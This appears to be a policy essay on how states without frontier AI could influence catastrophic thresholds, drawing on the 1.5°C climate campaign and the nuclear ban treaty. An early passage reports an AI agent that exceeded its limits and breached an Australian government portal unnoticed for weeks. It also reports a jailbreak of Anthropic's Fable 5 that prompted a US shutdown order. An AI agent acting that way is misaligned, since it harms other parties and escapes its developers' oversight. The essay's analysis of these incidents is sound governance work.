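On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against dangerous uses, such as cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed, and Anthropic offered it only to selected users such as cyber defenders, infrastructure providers and biology researchers. NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026) reports that about 200 organisations, including the US government, had access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos models.

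Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that the company received the order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, while Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals* dates the order to Thursday. The order relied on export control law, which restricts sales of sensitive technology abroad. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model.

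Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. They stayed off for 18 days, until about the end of June. Anthropic's other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

There is little public evidence for the order, and nearly all of it comes from Anthropic, the company the order restricted. *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic believed the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards of Fable 5. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws. It argued that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and said the government had provided only verbal evidence. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond to Gold's request for comment. *US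 blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) also says officials had reportedly found ways past the safeguards.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem. The government may have known things it could not safely publish, since details of a working jailbreak would help attackers. But the two were also in a wider dispute. Earlier in the year, the administration had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company insisted on safeguards for military uses of its models, and Anthropic had sued. Foreign governments had little evidence to tell whether the order was a response to a real danger or a further step in that dispute.

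It is unclear whether the US government consulted any other government before issuing the order, and the three days between the release and the order left little time to do so. In the weeks before the release, the United Kingdom's AI safety institute had helped to test Fable 5's defences, alongside American agencies and private firms. According to Anthropic, the testers found no single method that defeated all the safeguards. The order still applied to British nationals, since it covered "any foreign national".

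The order's scope is odd for a safety measure. If the jailbreak made Fable 5 dangerous, an American criminal could have used it against a hospital in Nairobi as easily as a foreign one could. The order treated foreign nationality as the risk, and Americans would have kept access to the models if Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality. Because it couldn't, it shut the models down for everyone, which may well have given other countries some protection.

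Most users abroad probably lost little, since they could switch to Anthropic's older models or to a competitor's. Foreign defenders with access to Mythos 5 had a stronger complaint, because they lost a tool that helped them find weaknesses before attackers could. The order also showed governments everywhere that Washington can, within hours, cut off a service they rely on, and this dependence limits how hard they can bargain.

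### What the two events mean for catastrophic thresholds

In the Australian case, an American company let an agent run with too little supervision, which led to a breach of another country's system. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the American government made a safety decision on everyone's behalf and withdrew a product from people who had no say.

Australia has the stronger grievance. It had done nothing to invite the intrusion, and a state's control over its own computer systems is a far more basic interest than access to a new foreign product. The users of Fable 5 lost a product that Anthropic had sold for three days and that no foreign state had a clear right to demand. Requiring the US to consult other governments beforehand could also be dangerous. If a jailbreak allowed serious attacks, the Commerce Department should not have to wait for replies from 190 governments before acting. Other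 governments could more reasonably ask for an explanation afterwards and a way to have the evidence reviewed, in confidence if necessary.

When the OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal on 18 June, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been offline for six days. The US government had acted within days over a suspected weakness in a publicly sold model, but nobody noticed when another company's unreleased agent broke into an allied government's website. A foreign government with a say only over when companies may release a model would therefore have had no say over that agent. Safeguards during training matter at least as much as the release threshold for systems that might escape their operators' control.

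A right to prompt information would have let Australian officials take the portal offline about a month earlier, but it would not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI did not know about it either. Prevention would have required influence over how OpenAI supervises its agents in training, a much larger demand to make of a foreign company.

Neither event should be read as a small catastrophe. Copying statistics from an old portal takes far less ability than shutting down a power grid, and it isn't evidence about biological weapons, which many of the companies' thresholds address. One breach also isn't enough to estimate how probable a disaster is. But small failures can have the same causes as large ones, which is presumably why the Australian review also aims to encourage companies to report near misses. In this case, an agent exceeded its limits and its developer took 54 days to find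 out. If a more capable agent had damaged something important, a warning after 83 days would have been useless.

The American order is evidence that a government can halt a frontier model quickly, at least once it is on sale. Anthropic complied the same evening, even though it counted hundreds of millions of people with access. But the order only stopped people from using the models. It did not require Anthropic to delete them or stop developing new ones, so it is a poor test of the harder halt that OpenAI's "Critical" level prescribes.

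The order also exposed a gap in the existing thresholds. Anthropic protested that the same standard, applied to all developers, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That may be true if, as the company says, no developer has perfect protection against jailbreaks. The government could have answered that some models are dangerous enough to justify a halt anyway. Settling the argument required a figure, agreed beforehand, for how reliable the safeguards on such a model must be. Neither side could point to one, and the Commerce Department decided the question for the whole world on a Friday evening.

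## Small island states and the 1.5°C limit

Governments agreed in advance on a limit for global warming, and countries that cause almost none of the warming made it stricter. In 2009 the large emitters wanted to keep the rise in global temperature below 2°C. In 2015 some 195 governments also promised to try for 1.5°C, as small island states had demanded for years, and in 2025 the International Court of Justice treated 1.5°C as the main goal. Warming has continued. The case is good evidence that states without power over a danger can change the official limit on it, but much weaker evidence that others will respect that limit.

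### From Copenhagen to Cancún

The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but sets no numerical limit. According to the book chapter *Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS)*, the alliance has argued for the most vulnerable countries in UNFCCC talks from the outset. The Wilson Center's *Small Island States and the Paris Agreement* reports that this negotiating bloc of island and low-lying coastal countries had 44 members and observers. One of them, the Marshall Islands, is a country of coral atolls that accounts for 0.00% of world emissions. King, a journalist at the Paris talks, describes regular "king tides" that wreck homes in its capital. The country's foreign minister, Tony de Brum, told Carbon Brief that AOSIS gave the smallest states "as loud a voice as anybody else".

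Governments had agreed in Bali to negotiate a long-term global goal by the Copenhagen conference of December 2009 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009*, 2009). The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) campaigned under the slogan "1.5 to stay alive". Common Dreams (2015) credits the slogan with rallying over 100 nations and allying the islands with the African bloc. Desmond Tutu, the South African archbishop, wrote that a goal of about 2°C would "condemn Africa to incineration".

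The leaders who drafted the UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* chose 2°C anyway. They wrote that they recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below that level, which presented a choice about acceptable danger as a scientific finding. But UNFCCC conferences decide by consensus, and the full conference did not adopt the Accord. Its decision only "takes note" of it. Macey (2020), in *The 2020 Climate Change Regime*, writes that at the conferences before Paris, the big countries commonly crafted the final deal and squeezed out the islands' concerns. Under a consensus rule, a small state can help block a text but cannot force other countries to improve it.

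A year later, in Cancún, governments formally adopted the 2°C goal and agreed to review periodically whether it was adequate. The first review, in 2013–2015, had to consider strengthening the goal, including to 1.5°C. This was probably the most useful thing the islands won before Paris. It kept 1.5°C on the official agenda after the large emitters had rejected it, and the review would end in the year of the next big treaty conference.

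### The expert dialogue

To support the review, governments set up a "structured expert dialogue". Over four sessions between June 2013 and February 2015, 53 experts gave 60 presentations. Many of the experts came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The sessions were open to every government in the treaty, so a delegate from Tuvalu had the same chance as one from the United States to question the scientists in person. Delegates asked about 260 questions.

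The UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015) divides the adequacy of a warming limit into two questions: how severe the risks are at a given temperature, and whether they are unacceptably high. Scientists can estimate the severity, but acceptability requires a value judgement, and the answer differs between places. The experts said that even the 0.85°C of warming at that point could be unsafe for a village already facing severe impacts. They also acknowledged that global risk ratings hide local ones. In a discussion of how far people could adapt to higher temperatures, participants pointed out that forced relocation is hardly an option for small islands because it would fundamentally change people's livelihoods and culture.

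The experts then compared the two limits:

| | At 1.5°C | At 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Coral reefs | Up to half may remain | Very high risk of mass bleaching |
| Long-term sea level rise | May stay below 1 metre | May exceed 1 metre |
| Wild species | Most could move fast enough to keep up with the changing climate | Some could not |
| Arctic summer sea ice | Some may remain | Much less than today |
| Oceans | Moderate effects from acidification | High risk from warming and acidification combined |

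The two officials who ran the dialogue and wrote its conclusions rejected 2°C as a "guardrail", a level up to which everyone is safe. They proposed treating it as a "defence line" that governments should defend stringently, and said that less warming would always be preferable.

The officials were more cautious about 1.5°C. Few studies had examined it, so the IPCC's experts had to improvise. Using a scale of risk levels that started at "very low", they estimated that key risks would be half a level higher on average at 2°C than at 1.5°C. The stricter limit would cost more and depend more on removing carbon dioxide from the air, which could compete with food production for land. The officials still suggested that, as a precaution, governments aim as far below 2°C as possible. The dialogue meant that large emitters could no longer claim that science had endorsed 2°C, though it did not prove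 that 1.5°C was the right limit.

Climate Action Network's *Remember the Science* (2015), a newsletter from a network of campaign groups, recounts that in June 2015 Saudi Arabia and other opponents sidelined an agreement to pass the findings on to the body negotiating the Paris treaty. The findings were already public by then. The newsletter is partisan, but its account is consistent with how consensus works, since the rule that helped the islands also protected the oil producers.

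### The bargain in Paris

In September 2015 Pacific leaders called for a goal below 1.5°C, and France, the host of the coming conference, invited them to a summit shortly before it began. According to *Negotiating the Paris Agreement*, a collection of insiders' accounts, the St Lucian minister Fletcher was uniting the Caribbean delegations around "1.5 to stay alive" when the French presidency asked him to chair the talks on ambition. As chair he had to be impartial, although his own constituents' survival depended on the outcome.

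On 6 December, halfway through the conference, ministers and envoys from the Marshall Islands, Tuvalu, Angola, Mexico, Norway, the EU, the United States and several other countries met for dinner at a Paris restaurant because they feared a weak deal. The "High Ambition Coalition" grew out of this meeting, but Climate Home News could not establish whose idea it was. The EU's climate commissioner called it a "masterplan" from Brussels, while others credited de Brum, who had been building alliances for a year. The Philippine Daily Inquirer's *What's behind movement for 'high ambition' in Paris?* reports that the American negotiator, Todd Stern, used the name in public the next day. According to The Green Times' *Climate coalition pushes for binding and ambitious deal in Paris* (2015), the coalition soon spoke for more than 100 of the 195 countries present, including 79 from Africa, the Caribbean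 and the Pacific, every EU member and the United States.

Members of the High Ambition Coalition wanted different temperature goals. Tony de Brum of the Marshall Islands asked for "strong recognition of the below 1.5-degree temperature goal". The United States seemed content to keep 2°C as the core goal, though it would accept a mention of 1.5°C. Article 2 of the Paris Agreement is close to the American position. It commits governments to keeping warming "well below 2°C" and to "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C, which is weaker than the "well below 1.5 degrees" that the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) had requested.

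The islands also made a concession on "loss and damage", meaning the harm that climate change does to vulnerable countries. They had long sought recognition of this harm, and Article 8 of the treaty covers it. But the decision by which the conference adopted the treaty states that the article "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation", a clause reproduced in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). The islands accepted this clause and the mention of 1.5°C in the same package, though it is uncertain whether negotiators traded one directly for the other. Macey notes that without liability, the later work on loss and damage brought no additional source of money.

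Under the other concession, which applied to every country, each government writes its own pledge to cut emissions, and the committee that oversees compliance is "non-adversarial and non-punitive". No country had to accept a fixed share of the effort that 1.5°C would require. This presumably made the limit much easier to grant, because a large emitter could agree to it in Paris and decide at home how much to do about it.

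Finally, the package invited the IPCC to study 1.5°C properly. Macey considers this a necessary complement to the political win, since the goal would have had no effect if there were no way to reach it. The IPCC's 2018 report concluded that the extra half degree would make the effects significantly more severe and that staying within 1.5°C was still technically possible, though Macey thinks it relied on "some heroic assumptions" about international cooperation. At that year's climate conference, the islands wanted governments to "welcome" the report. Kuwait, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States refused, and the islands lost the argument. But the dispute drew public attention to the findings, which Macey thinks may have been more useful than a formal welcome.

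### Why the islands got their number

Participants and scholars explain the result differently, and several of them had a part in it. The islands' membership in the treaty and their power to block decisions clearly mattered, because without these there would have been no review in 2013–2015. But the islands had both in 2009, when they failed, and Saudi Arabia could also block decisions.

The islands' moral standing also cannot fully explain why the 1.5°C limit gained more support in Paris than in Copenhagen. Macey calls the moral force of their appeals "inescapable", since they were among the most vulnerable countries and the least responsible. This probably helped them recruit allies, and it made opposing them openly embarrassing. But it was just as true in Copenhagen, so something else must have changed before Paris.

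The science changed, or at least its official reading did. Benjamin and Thomas (2019), in *1.5 To Stay Alive?*, argue that the 1.5°C goal resulted "mainly" from the expert dialogue. They are right that the dialogue removed the best argument for stopping at 2°C, but it can't be the whole explanation. The officials who ran it called the evidence on 1.5°C less robust, and governments adopted the treaty three years before the IPCC's thorough study, which they would have waited for if science alone had decided the matter.

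The islands' allies also changed. Yamin (2021), in *The High Ambition Coalition*, traces the coalition to the failure in Copenhagen, where progressive countries had been "stuck in silos within their own coalitions". Over the following years they met in informal groups and built relationships, and by 2015 the vulnerable countries and some major emitters could act as a majority. Yamin advised the Marshall Islands, so she is not a neutral witness. Neither is Arias Cañete, the EU commissioner, who called the treaty "a major win for Europe and its allies" in *EU Climate Commissioner*. Macey gives much of the credit to French diplomacy instead. In all three accounts, though, larger states decided to work with the islands.

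The island states' allies best explain why the breakthrough came in 2015, and those allies' limited commitment explains the soft wording. The dialogue and the review explain why 1.5°C was a serious option by then. The islands' seat in the negotiations made both possible, but it had achieved little on its own. It was also important that agreeing required little of countries in the short term. Yamin attributes the coalition's later demise partly to the failure of the EU and others to deliver and partly to Donald Trump's election, which suggests that the large allies had promised more than they were ready to do.

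### What became of the limit

Governments have repeated the promise in stronger words. In Glasgow in 2021, they resolved to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C. In 2023, at the end of the first global review of progress under the treaty, they encouraged one another to align their pledges with that limit, but admitted that they were "not yet collectively on track". For a good chance of staying near 1.5°C, the world would have to cut greenhouse gas emissions from 2019 levels by 43% by 2030 and 60% by 2035.

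Climate Analytics (2025), a research institute, reports that the average global temperature in 2024 was more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, making it the warmest year on record. This did not formally break the limit, because the limit refers to human-caused warming over 20 to 30 years, and a single year also reflects natural swings such as El Niño. The institute's *Understanding the Paris Agreement’s Long Term Temperature Goal* (2022) explains that one reading of Article 2 allows a temporary "overshoot", provided that warming always stays well below 2°C.

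In September 2026 the UN Environment Programme published a report on how to limit overshoot of 1.5°C, according to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *AOSIS rejects calls to abandon 1.5C goal amid overshoot warning*. In AOSIS's *Countries Cannot Walk Away From 1.5C* (2026), the islands replied that 1.5°C is not a goal that countries can "waffle on or walk away from". They have a good point, since every tenth of a degree does further damage and a later return to 1.5°C would still help, though that would be little comfort to a country that had already lost land to the sea.

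The islands' greatest success since Paris has been in court. A campaign that began with 27 students led the UN General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice in 2023 what international law requires of states on climate change. The 15 judges issued a unanimous opinion in July 2025. Carbon Brief's *ICJ* points out that the opinion does not bind governments, though it may influence later lawsuits.

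The Court went further than the treaty's wording on the temperature goal. It treated the decisions of 2021 and 2023 as agreements about how to interpret the treaty, and concluded that 1.5°C is "the parties' agreed primary temperature goal". Foster, in *Implications for continued fossil fuel exploration, exploitation, export and consumption*, considers this significant because Article 2 contains two goals and the Court focused clearly on the stricter one. According to IISD's *ICJ Sets Legal Benchmark for Climate Action* (2025), the judges noted that even 1.5°C of warming is not considered safe.

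The Court then used the goal to judge what governments are obliged to do. It held that each national pledge must be more demanding than the last, reflect the country's highest possible ambition and be capable of making an adequate contribution to the temperature goal, rejecting some states' argument that the content of a pledge was entirely up to them. A state must also regulate private companies with due diligence, and failing to do so is a wrongful act by the state itself.

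The judges also read the 2015 concession on liability narrowly, as a statement about Article 8 alone, so a state that breaches its climate duties is still responsible under the ordinary rules of international law. An injured state would have to prove that the breach caused its losses, which is hard when many countries have emitted for more than a century, but the Court held that this is possible in principle. The islands seem to have given away less in Paris than first appeared. The wording on 1.5°C, which looked weak in 2015, also became stronger because governments kept repeating it.

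### How far the comparison with AI goes

A temperature limit is much easier to agree on than a capability threshold. Anyone can read the published global average temperature, and no emitter controls the measurements. The scientists in the dialogue also described a roughly linear relationship between total carbon dioxide emissions to date and the resulting warming. A temperature limit therefore implies a budget for all future emissions, from which one can work out how fast emissions must fall. For 2°C, the IPCC put the necessary cut at 40–70% between 2010 and 2050.

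AI has no such chain linking a limit to action. There are many different tests for dangerous abilities, and companies mostly run them themselves. Companies can also revise their own thresholds, as Anthropic did in May 2026. The computing power used in training is the closest thing to a public measure, but it is only a loose guide to danger. If Tuvalu's government doubted that a model was below a threshold, it would have no independent figure to consult.

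This difference is one of degree, because temperature is an imperfect measure too. The experts warned that a limit based on temperature alone could overlook ocean acidification and some of the rise in sea level, but they found that adding further limits would only reinforce the case for cutting emissions quickly. Governments could likewise accept an imperfect measure of AI if several measures supported the same precaution, though they would first need tests that the developers do not control.

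A bigger problem for the analogy is that harm from AI may not build up gradually. Warming does more damage as it increases, and the islands could point to flooded homes while the limit was still being negotiated. A dangerous AI model might do no visible harm until someone used it to start a pandemic. Non-developer states can point to incidents such as the breach of the Australian Medicare portal, but copied statistics are unlikely to persuade a conference the way flooded villages did.

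If governments miss 1.5°C and stop at 1.6°C, they will still have prevented a great deal of damage, so a promise of "pursuing efforts" has some value. An AI developer that pursued efforts to stay below a catastrophic threshold and narrowly failed might have prevented nothing. Countries without frontier AI would therefore need a firmer commitment than small island states got, and the islands got theirs partly because it was weak. A threshold that stops a company from releasing a finished model causes an immediate and obvious loss, and the United States or China would resist it much harder than a distant temperature goal.

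The islands could also make their demand within a treaty whose members had already accepted the aim of preventing dangerous climate change, which let them argue about what "dangerous" meant. No comparable body exists for AI, and the series of summits from Bletchley to Bridgetown, in Barbados, is not a treaty. States that don't develop frontier AI would have to win a place in negotiations before they could argue there for a limit. But a limit on frontier AI would need far fewer countries to cooperate than a limit on emissions, as long as they included both the United States and China.

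The Cancún review is probably the part of the islands' method that would transfer best to AI. Governments could provisionally accept the companies' thresholds, name a stricter alternative, and set a date by which independent experts must examine both in sessions open to every country. Developers could agree to this more easily than to a veto, because it would not require them to change anything at first. The examination would be harder than it was for climate change, because the IPCC assesses published research, while much of the evidence about frontier models belongs to the companies and some of it would help an attacker.

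The General Assembly could also ask the Court for an advisory opinion on AI, without the consent of the United States or China. The judges could find that the duties to prevent serious harm and to regulate private companies extend to AI. But governments have not agreed on a limit for AI, as they had on 1.5°C for climate change, so the judges would have no agreed limit against which to measure a government's pledge.

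## The humanitarian initiative and the nuclear ban treaty

The island states got their number into a treaty that the large emitters had joined, whereas states without nuclear weapons wrote a treaty without the countries whose weapons they wanted to abolish. In July 2017, 122 governments adopted a complete ban on nuclear weapons, and a majority of the world's states have since signed or joined it. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026) notes that none of the nine nuclear-armed countries has done so. Those countries have more usable warheads now than in 2017. Countries without frontier AI could write an AI treaty in the same way, so it matters whether the nuclear one has achieved anything.

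### From deterrence to victims

For decades governments discussed nuclear weapons mainly in terms of deterrence, the theory that nobody will attack a country that can destroy the attacker in return. A diplomat from Costa Rica had little to contribute, because nuclear-armed states kept the important facts secret, including their targets, warheads and intentions. The "humanitarian initiative", led by governments such as Norway, Mexico and Austria together with the Red Cross and campaign groups, focused on what a nuclear explosion does to people. Doctors, climate scientists and relief workers can discuss those effects in public, and the victims may be in countries that have no nuclear weapons.

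The possessors had helped to open this discussion. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China), commits them to negotiate on disarmament and bars its other members from acquiring the weapons. In 2010 its members, including the five, agreed on a document that expressed deep concern about the humanitarian consequences of any nuclear use. Three conferences then worked out what those consequences would be:

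| Conference | Governments present | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo, March 2013 | 127 | No state or international body could adequately help the victims of a nuclear explosion |
| Nayarit, Mexico, February 2014 | 146 | The effects would cross borders and last for years; the Mexican chair called for new binding rules |
| Vienna, December 2014 | 158 | Austria pledged to work to close a "legal gap" on nuclear weapons |

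The five recognised nuclear-weapon states stayed away from Oslo and Nayarit, though the United States and the United Kingdom came to Vienna.

The Oslo finding was useful because it did not depend on how probable a nuclear war is. Estimates of that probability vary widely, and a nuclear-armed state can always say that its secret information supports a low one. But if no relief agency could cope with the aftermath, prevention is the only protection, regardless of whose estimate is better.

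The "legal gap" in Austria's pledge was that treaties banned biological and chemical weapons but none banned nuclear weapons. Austria made the pledge in its own name, so the conference did not have to agree on it. Other governments could endorse it one at a time, and more than 120 endorsed what became the Humanitarian Pledge. It did not commit them to a particular treaty, but it let the organisers count their likely supporters before risking a vote.

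Defenders of deterrence could reply that they already knew nuclear war would be horrible, and that the horror is what prevents it. Humanitarian evidence alone cannot refute this, because the disagreement is over whether the weapons prevent more war than they risk. The initiative also needed the premise that deterrence will sooner or later fail, through accident, misjudgement or a reckless leader, and that people who never agreed to run the risk would then die too. MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi* (2025) reports that the treaty's members made this externality argument in a March 2025 declaration, which said that deterrence rests on the very existence of a nuclear risk that threatens everyone's survival, including that of states that firmly oppose it.

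Doctors still make the humanitarian case. Kati Juva, co-president of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, spoke as a neurologist from Finland when she addressed the treaty's members on 3 December 2026 (IPPNW, 2026). Finland relies on American nuclear protection through NATO.

### Leaving the consensus forums

Supporters of the Humanitarian Pledge needed somewhere to negotiate, and the usual forums were of little use. NPT members review their treaty by consensus, and the 2015 review failed. RTTNews' *Number Of Nuclear Warheads On The Rise, UN Chief Warns* (2026) reports that when the 2026 review opened, its president recalled that the previous two had ended without agreement. The 2026 review also ended without agreement, according to Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the standing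 body for negotiating arms treaties, also works by consensus and has not produced a treaty since the mid-1990s.

In the UN General Assembly every state has one vote, a majority decides, and the five permanent members of the Security Council have no veto. The ban's supporters went there:

1. In late 2015 the Assembly set up a working group open to all states, and in August 2016 a majority of the group recommended negotiations.
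2. In December 2016 the Assembly voted by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to hold a negotiating conference.
3. The conference met for about four weeks in 2017 under the Assembly's rules, so no single state could block the text.
4. On 7 July 2017 it adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands, the only NATO member taking part, voted against, and Singapore abstained.
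5. The fiftieth state ratified the treaty in October 2020, and it took effect 90 days later, on 22 January 2021.

Supporters of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had used part of this route before. India blocked the test ban in the Conference on Disarmament in 1996, and Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it. But the treaty can take effect only once 44 named countries have all ratified it, and thirty years later it is still not in force. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* lists the United States, Russia and China among the states that have signed it but are not parties, and India, Pakistan and North Korea among those that have not signed. The drafters of the nuclear ban avoided this problem by requiring 50 ratifications from any countries, but this meant the treaty could take effect without covering any nuclear weapons.

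Each member of the ban promises "never under any circumstances" to:

- develop, test, produce, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons;
- transfer them to anyone, or receive them or control over them;
- use them or threaten to use them;
- assist, encourage or induce anyone to do these things, or seek such help;
- allow another state to station nuclear weapons on its territory.

The clause on assistance goes furthest beyond the NPT, under which most members had already renounced nuclear weapons but could still rely on an ally's arsenal. Under the ban, a member may not help to plan nuclear strikes or encourage an ally to keep its warheads. Members must also pass criminal laws against prohibited activities on their territory, help victims of nuclear use or testing under their jurisdiction, and clean up contaminated land. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested its bombs, is working with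 Kiribati to set up an international trust fund for victim assistance and cleanup, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan reaffirms nuclear disarmament commitment at first TPNW review conference*.

A nuclear-armed state could join the treaty in two ways. It could destroy its weapons first and let an international authority verify that it had, or it could join first, take its weapons out of operation immediately and destroy them under a plan with a deadline. The treaty leaves its members to designate that authority. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reports that they were still discussing how to advance a verification mechanism at their 2026 review conference. They have not urgently needed one because no nuclear-armed state has applied to join.

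### What the treaty has changed

The treaty had 75 parties and 26 further signatories on 30 November 2026, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). Parties and signatories together passed half of the world's 197 states in September 2025, when Kyrgyzstan signed and Ghana ratified. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025) gives the total then as 99. Norwegian People's Aid counts another 41 states that vote for the treaty in the General Assembly but have not signed it. All 54 African states support it in some way.

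Of the 122 states that voted to adopt the treaty in 2017, only 82 had signed or joined it by September 2023, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW*. Uptake has also slowed, with one new signature and one ratification in 2025.

The number of nuclear warheads available for military use, however, has risen every year since the treaty was adopted in 2017, from a low of 9,272 that year to 9,745 at the start of 2026, according to Norwegian People's Aid. The world total fell by 144 in 2025, to 12,187, but only because Russia and the United States dismantled some retired warheads. China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia all expanded their arsenals in 2025, and in March 2026 France announced its first increase in decades. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

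These figures are more credible because the monitor's editors would presumably have preferred ones more favorable to the ban. The Austrian government funds the monitor, and campaigners for the ban contribute to it.

Critics of the treaty say that it binds only states that had nothing to give up, and the monitor's own data largely support this. In 2025, 43 states had policies that conflicted with the treaty's prohibitions, and none of them was a party. Of the 74 parties at the end of that year, 60 already belonged to a regional treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of their part of the world. Two parties, South Africa and Kazakhstan, did give up warheads, but they did so in the early 1990s, before the treaty existed.

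Members did give up the options of acquiring nuclear weapons later or relying on an ally's for protection. Such promises could matter, since politicians in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea now openly discuss getting nuclear weapons. But none of those four countries has joined, and the countries most interested in nuclear weapons are the least likely to do so.

Supporters reply that the treaty works by making nuclear weapons shameful and so, over time, harder to keep. They have some evidence for this. The United States, Britain and France announced on the day of the 2017 vote that they would never join, and in 2020 the American government wrote to states that had ratified, urging them to withdraw. Governments rarely work this hard against a treaty they consider meaningless. In November 2022 the leaders of the G20, which includes several nuclear-armed states, declared the use or threat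 of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible", a few months after the ban's members had condemned all nuclear threats. Russia's threats over Ukraine probably suffice to explain the G20 statement, although the ban's members may have contributed to its wording.

Banks and pension funds offer a more direct test, because they can respond to stigma even where the government has not joined the treaty. In January 2018 ABP, the pension fund for Dutch public employees, announced that it would sell its holdings in makers of nuclear weapons, although the Netherlands had voted against the treaty six months earlier. Campaigners regard investment as a form of the assistance the treaty prohibits. But Norway's sovereign wealth fund had excluded such companies more than a decade before, so some investors reached the same decision without the treaty. Selling shares also does little to reduce an arsenal, because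 governments buy the missiles with tax revenue and a company with a government contract can usually find another lender.

The ban has had the least success with the states where stigma should have worked first. Norwegian People's Aid counts 33 "umbrella" states, which own no nuclear weapons but rely on an ally's, among them Germany, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Many are democracies with active disarmament movements, and several help maintain the arsenals by hosting weapons or joining exercises. Some attended the ban's first two meetings as observers, but the third, in March 2025, drew none of the 31 that vote against the treaty, a group that includes Norway, the host of the Oslo conference.

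Dependence on the United States also seems to have kept some countries out of the treaty despite their strong reasons to join. The Marshall Islands was the site of dozens of American nuclear tests and led the push to limit warming to 1.5°C, but it relies on the United States for its defence and had not signed by the end of 2025. Middle powers including Mexico, Indonesia and South Africa did join, and Brazil has signed but not ratified.

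The best defence of the treaty is that it opened for signature only nine years ago, and the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention gained members at a similar pace at first. However, the comparison makes the ban look more successful than it is, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sponsored both of those treaties, so their early members included states with something to give up. It is also hard to know how arsenals would have changed without the ban. Norwegian People's Aid attributes the growing reliance on nuclear weapons mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine, doubts about American protection and uncertainty about China. A treaty among other countries could hardly have outweighed those pressures, so the rising numbers are good evidence that the ban exerts little pressure but not that it backfired.

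Some of its supporters have reached the same view. At the first review conference, held in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, Libby Flatoff of the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, credited the treaty with reinforcing norms against nuclear threats, use and testing. But she told the delegates that it "has not put adequate pressure on the nuclear weapon states" (Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026)). She asked them to press the United States, Russia and China to freeze their arsenals and return to talks, steps that only nuclear-armed states can take.

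The South African ambassador Xolisa Mabhongo presided over the conference, according to *TPNW First Review Conference* by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its part in the treaty. Delegates were working on a final document meant as a plan of action for the next five years, and were still in session on the morning of 4 December, the last day. Any agreement would bind only the treaty's members.

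### The autonomous weapons talks

Governments that want rules on autonomous weapons have so far stayed in a forum that requires consensus, and it has not agreed on any. These weapons can find and attack targets without human control. Christof Heyns, an independent expert who reported to the Human Rights Council, brought the subject to the UN in 2013. Talks began the following year under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts especially cruel arms such as blinding lasers. Any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

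The convention's review conference in November 2026 was supposed to be the turning point. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations, and he urged delegates in a video message to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). The Red Cross wanted a text within a year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations, and nearly 100 countries pushed for binding rules (Mother Jones, 2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

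On 21 November the conference agreed to two more years of talks. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that delegates are to "elaborate" a possible accord, legally binding or not, by 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

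Nearly 100 states is slightly fewer than the 113 that voted in 2016 to open negotiations on the nuclear ban, but it would probably be enough to open negotiations on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly, where most resolutions need only a majority of those voting. These states would also gain some new allies, such as Belgium, which hosts American nuclear weapons and opposes the nuclear ban but co-sponsored the proposal on autonomous weapons. Governments have gone outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons before, when they wrote a separate ban on landmines in 1997.

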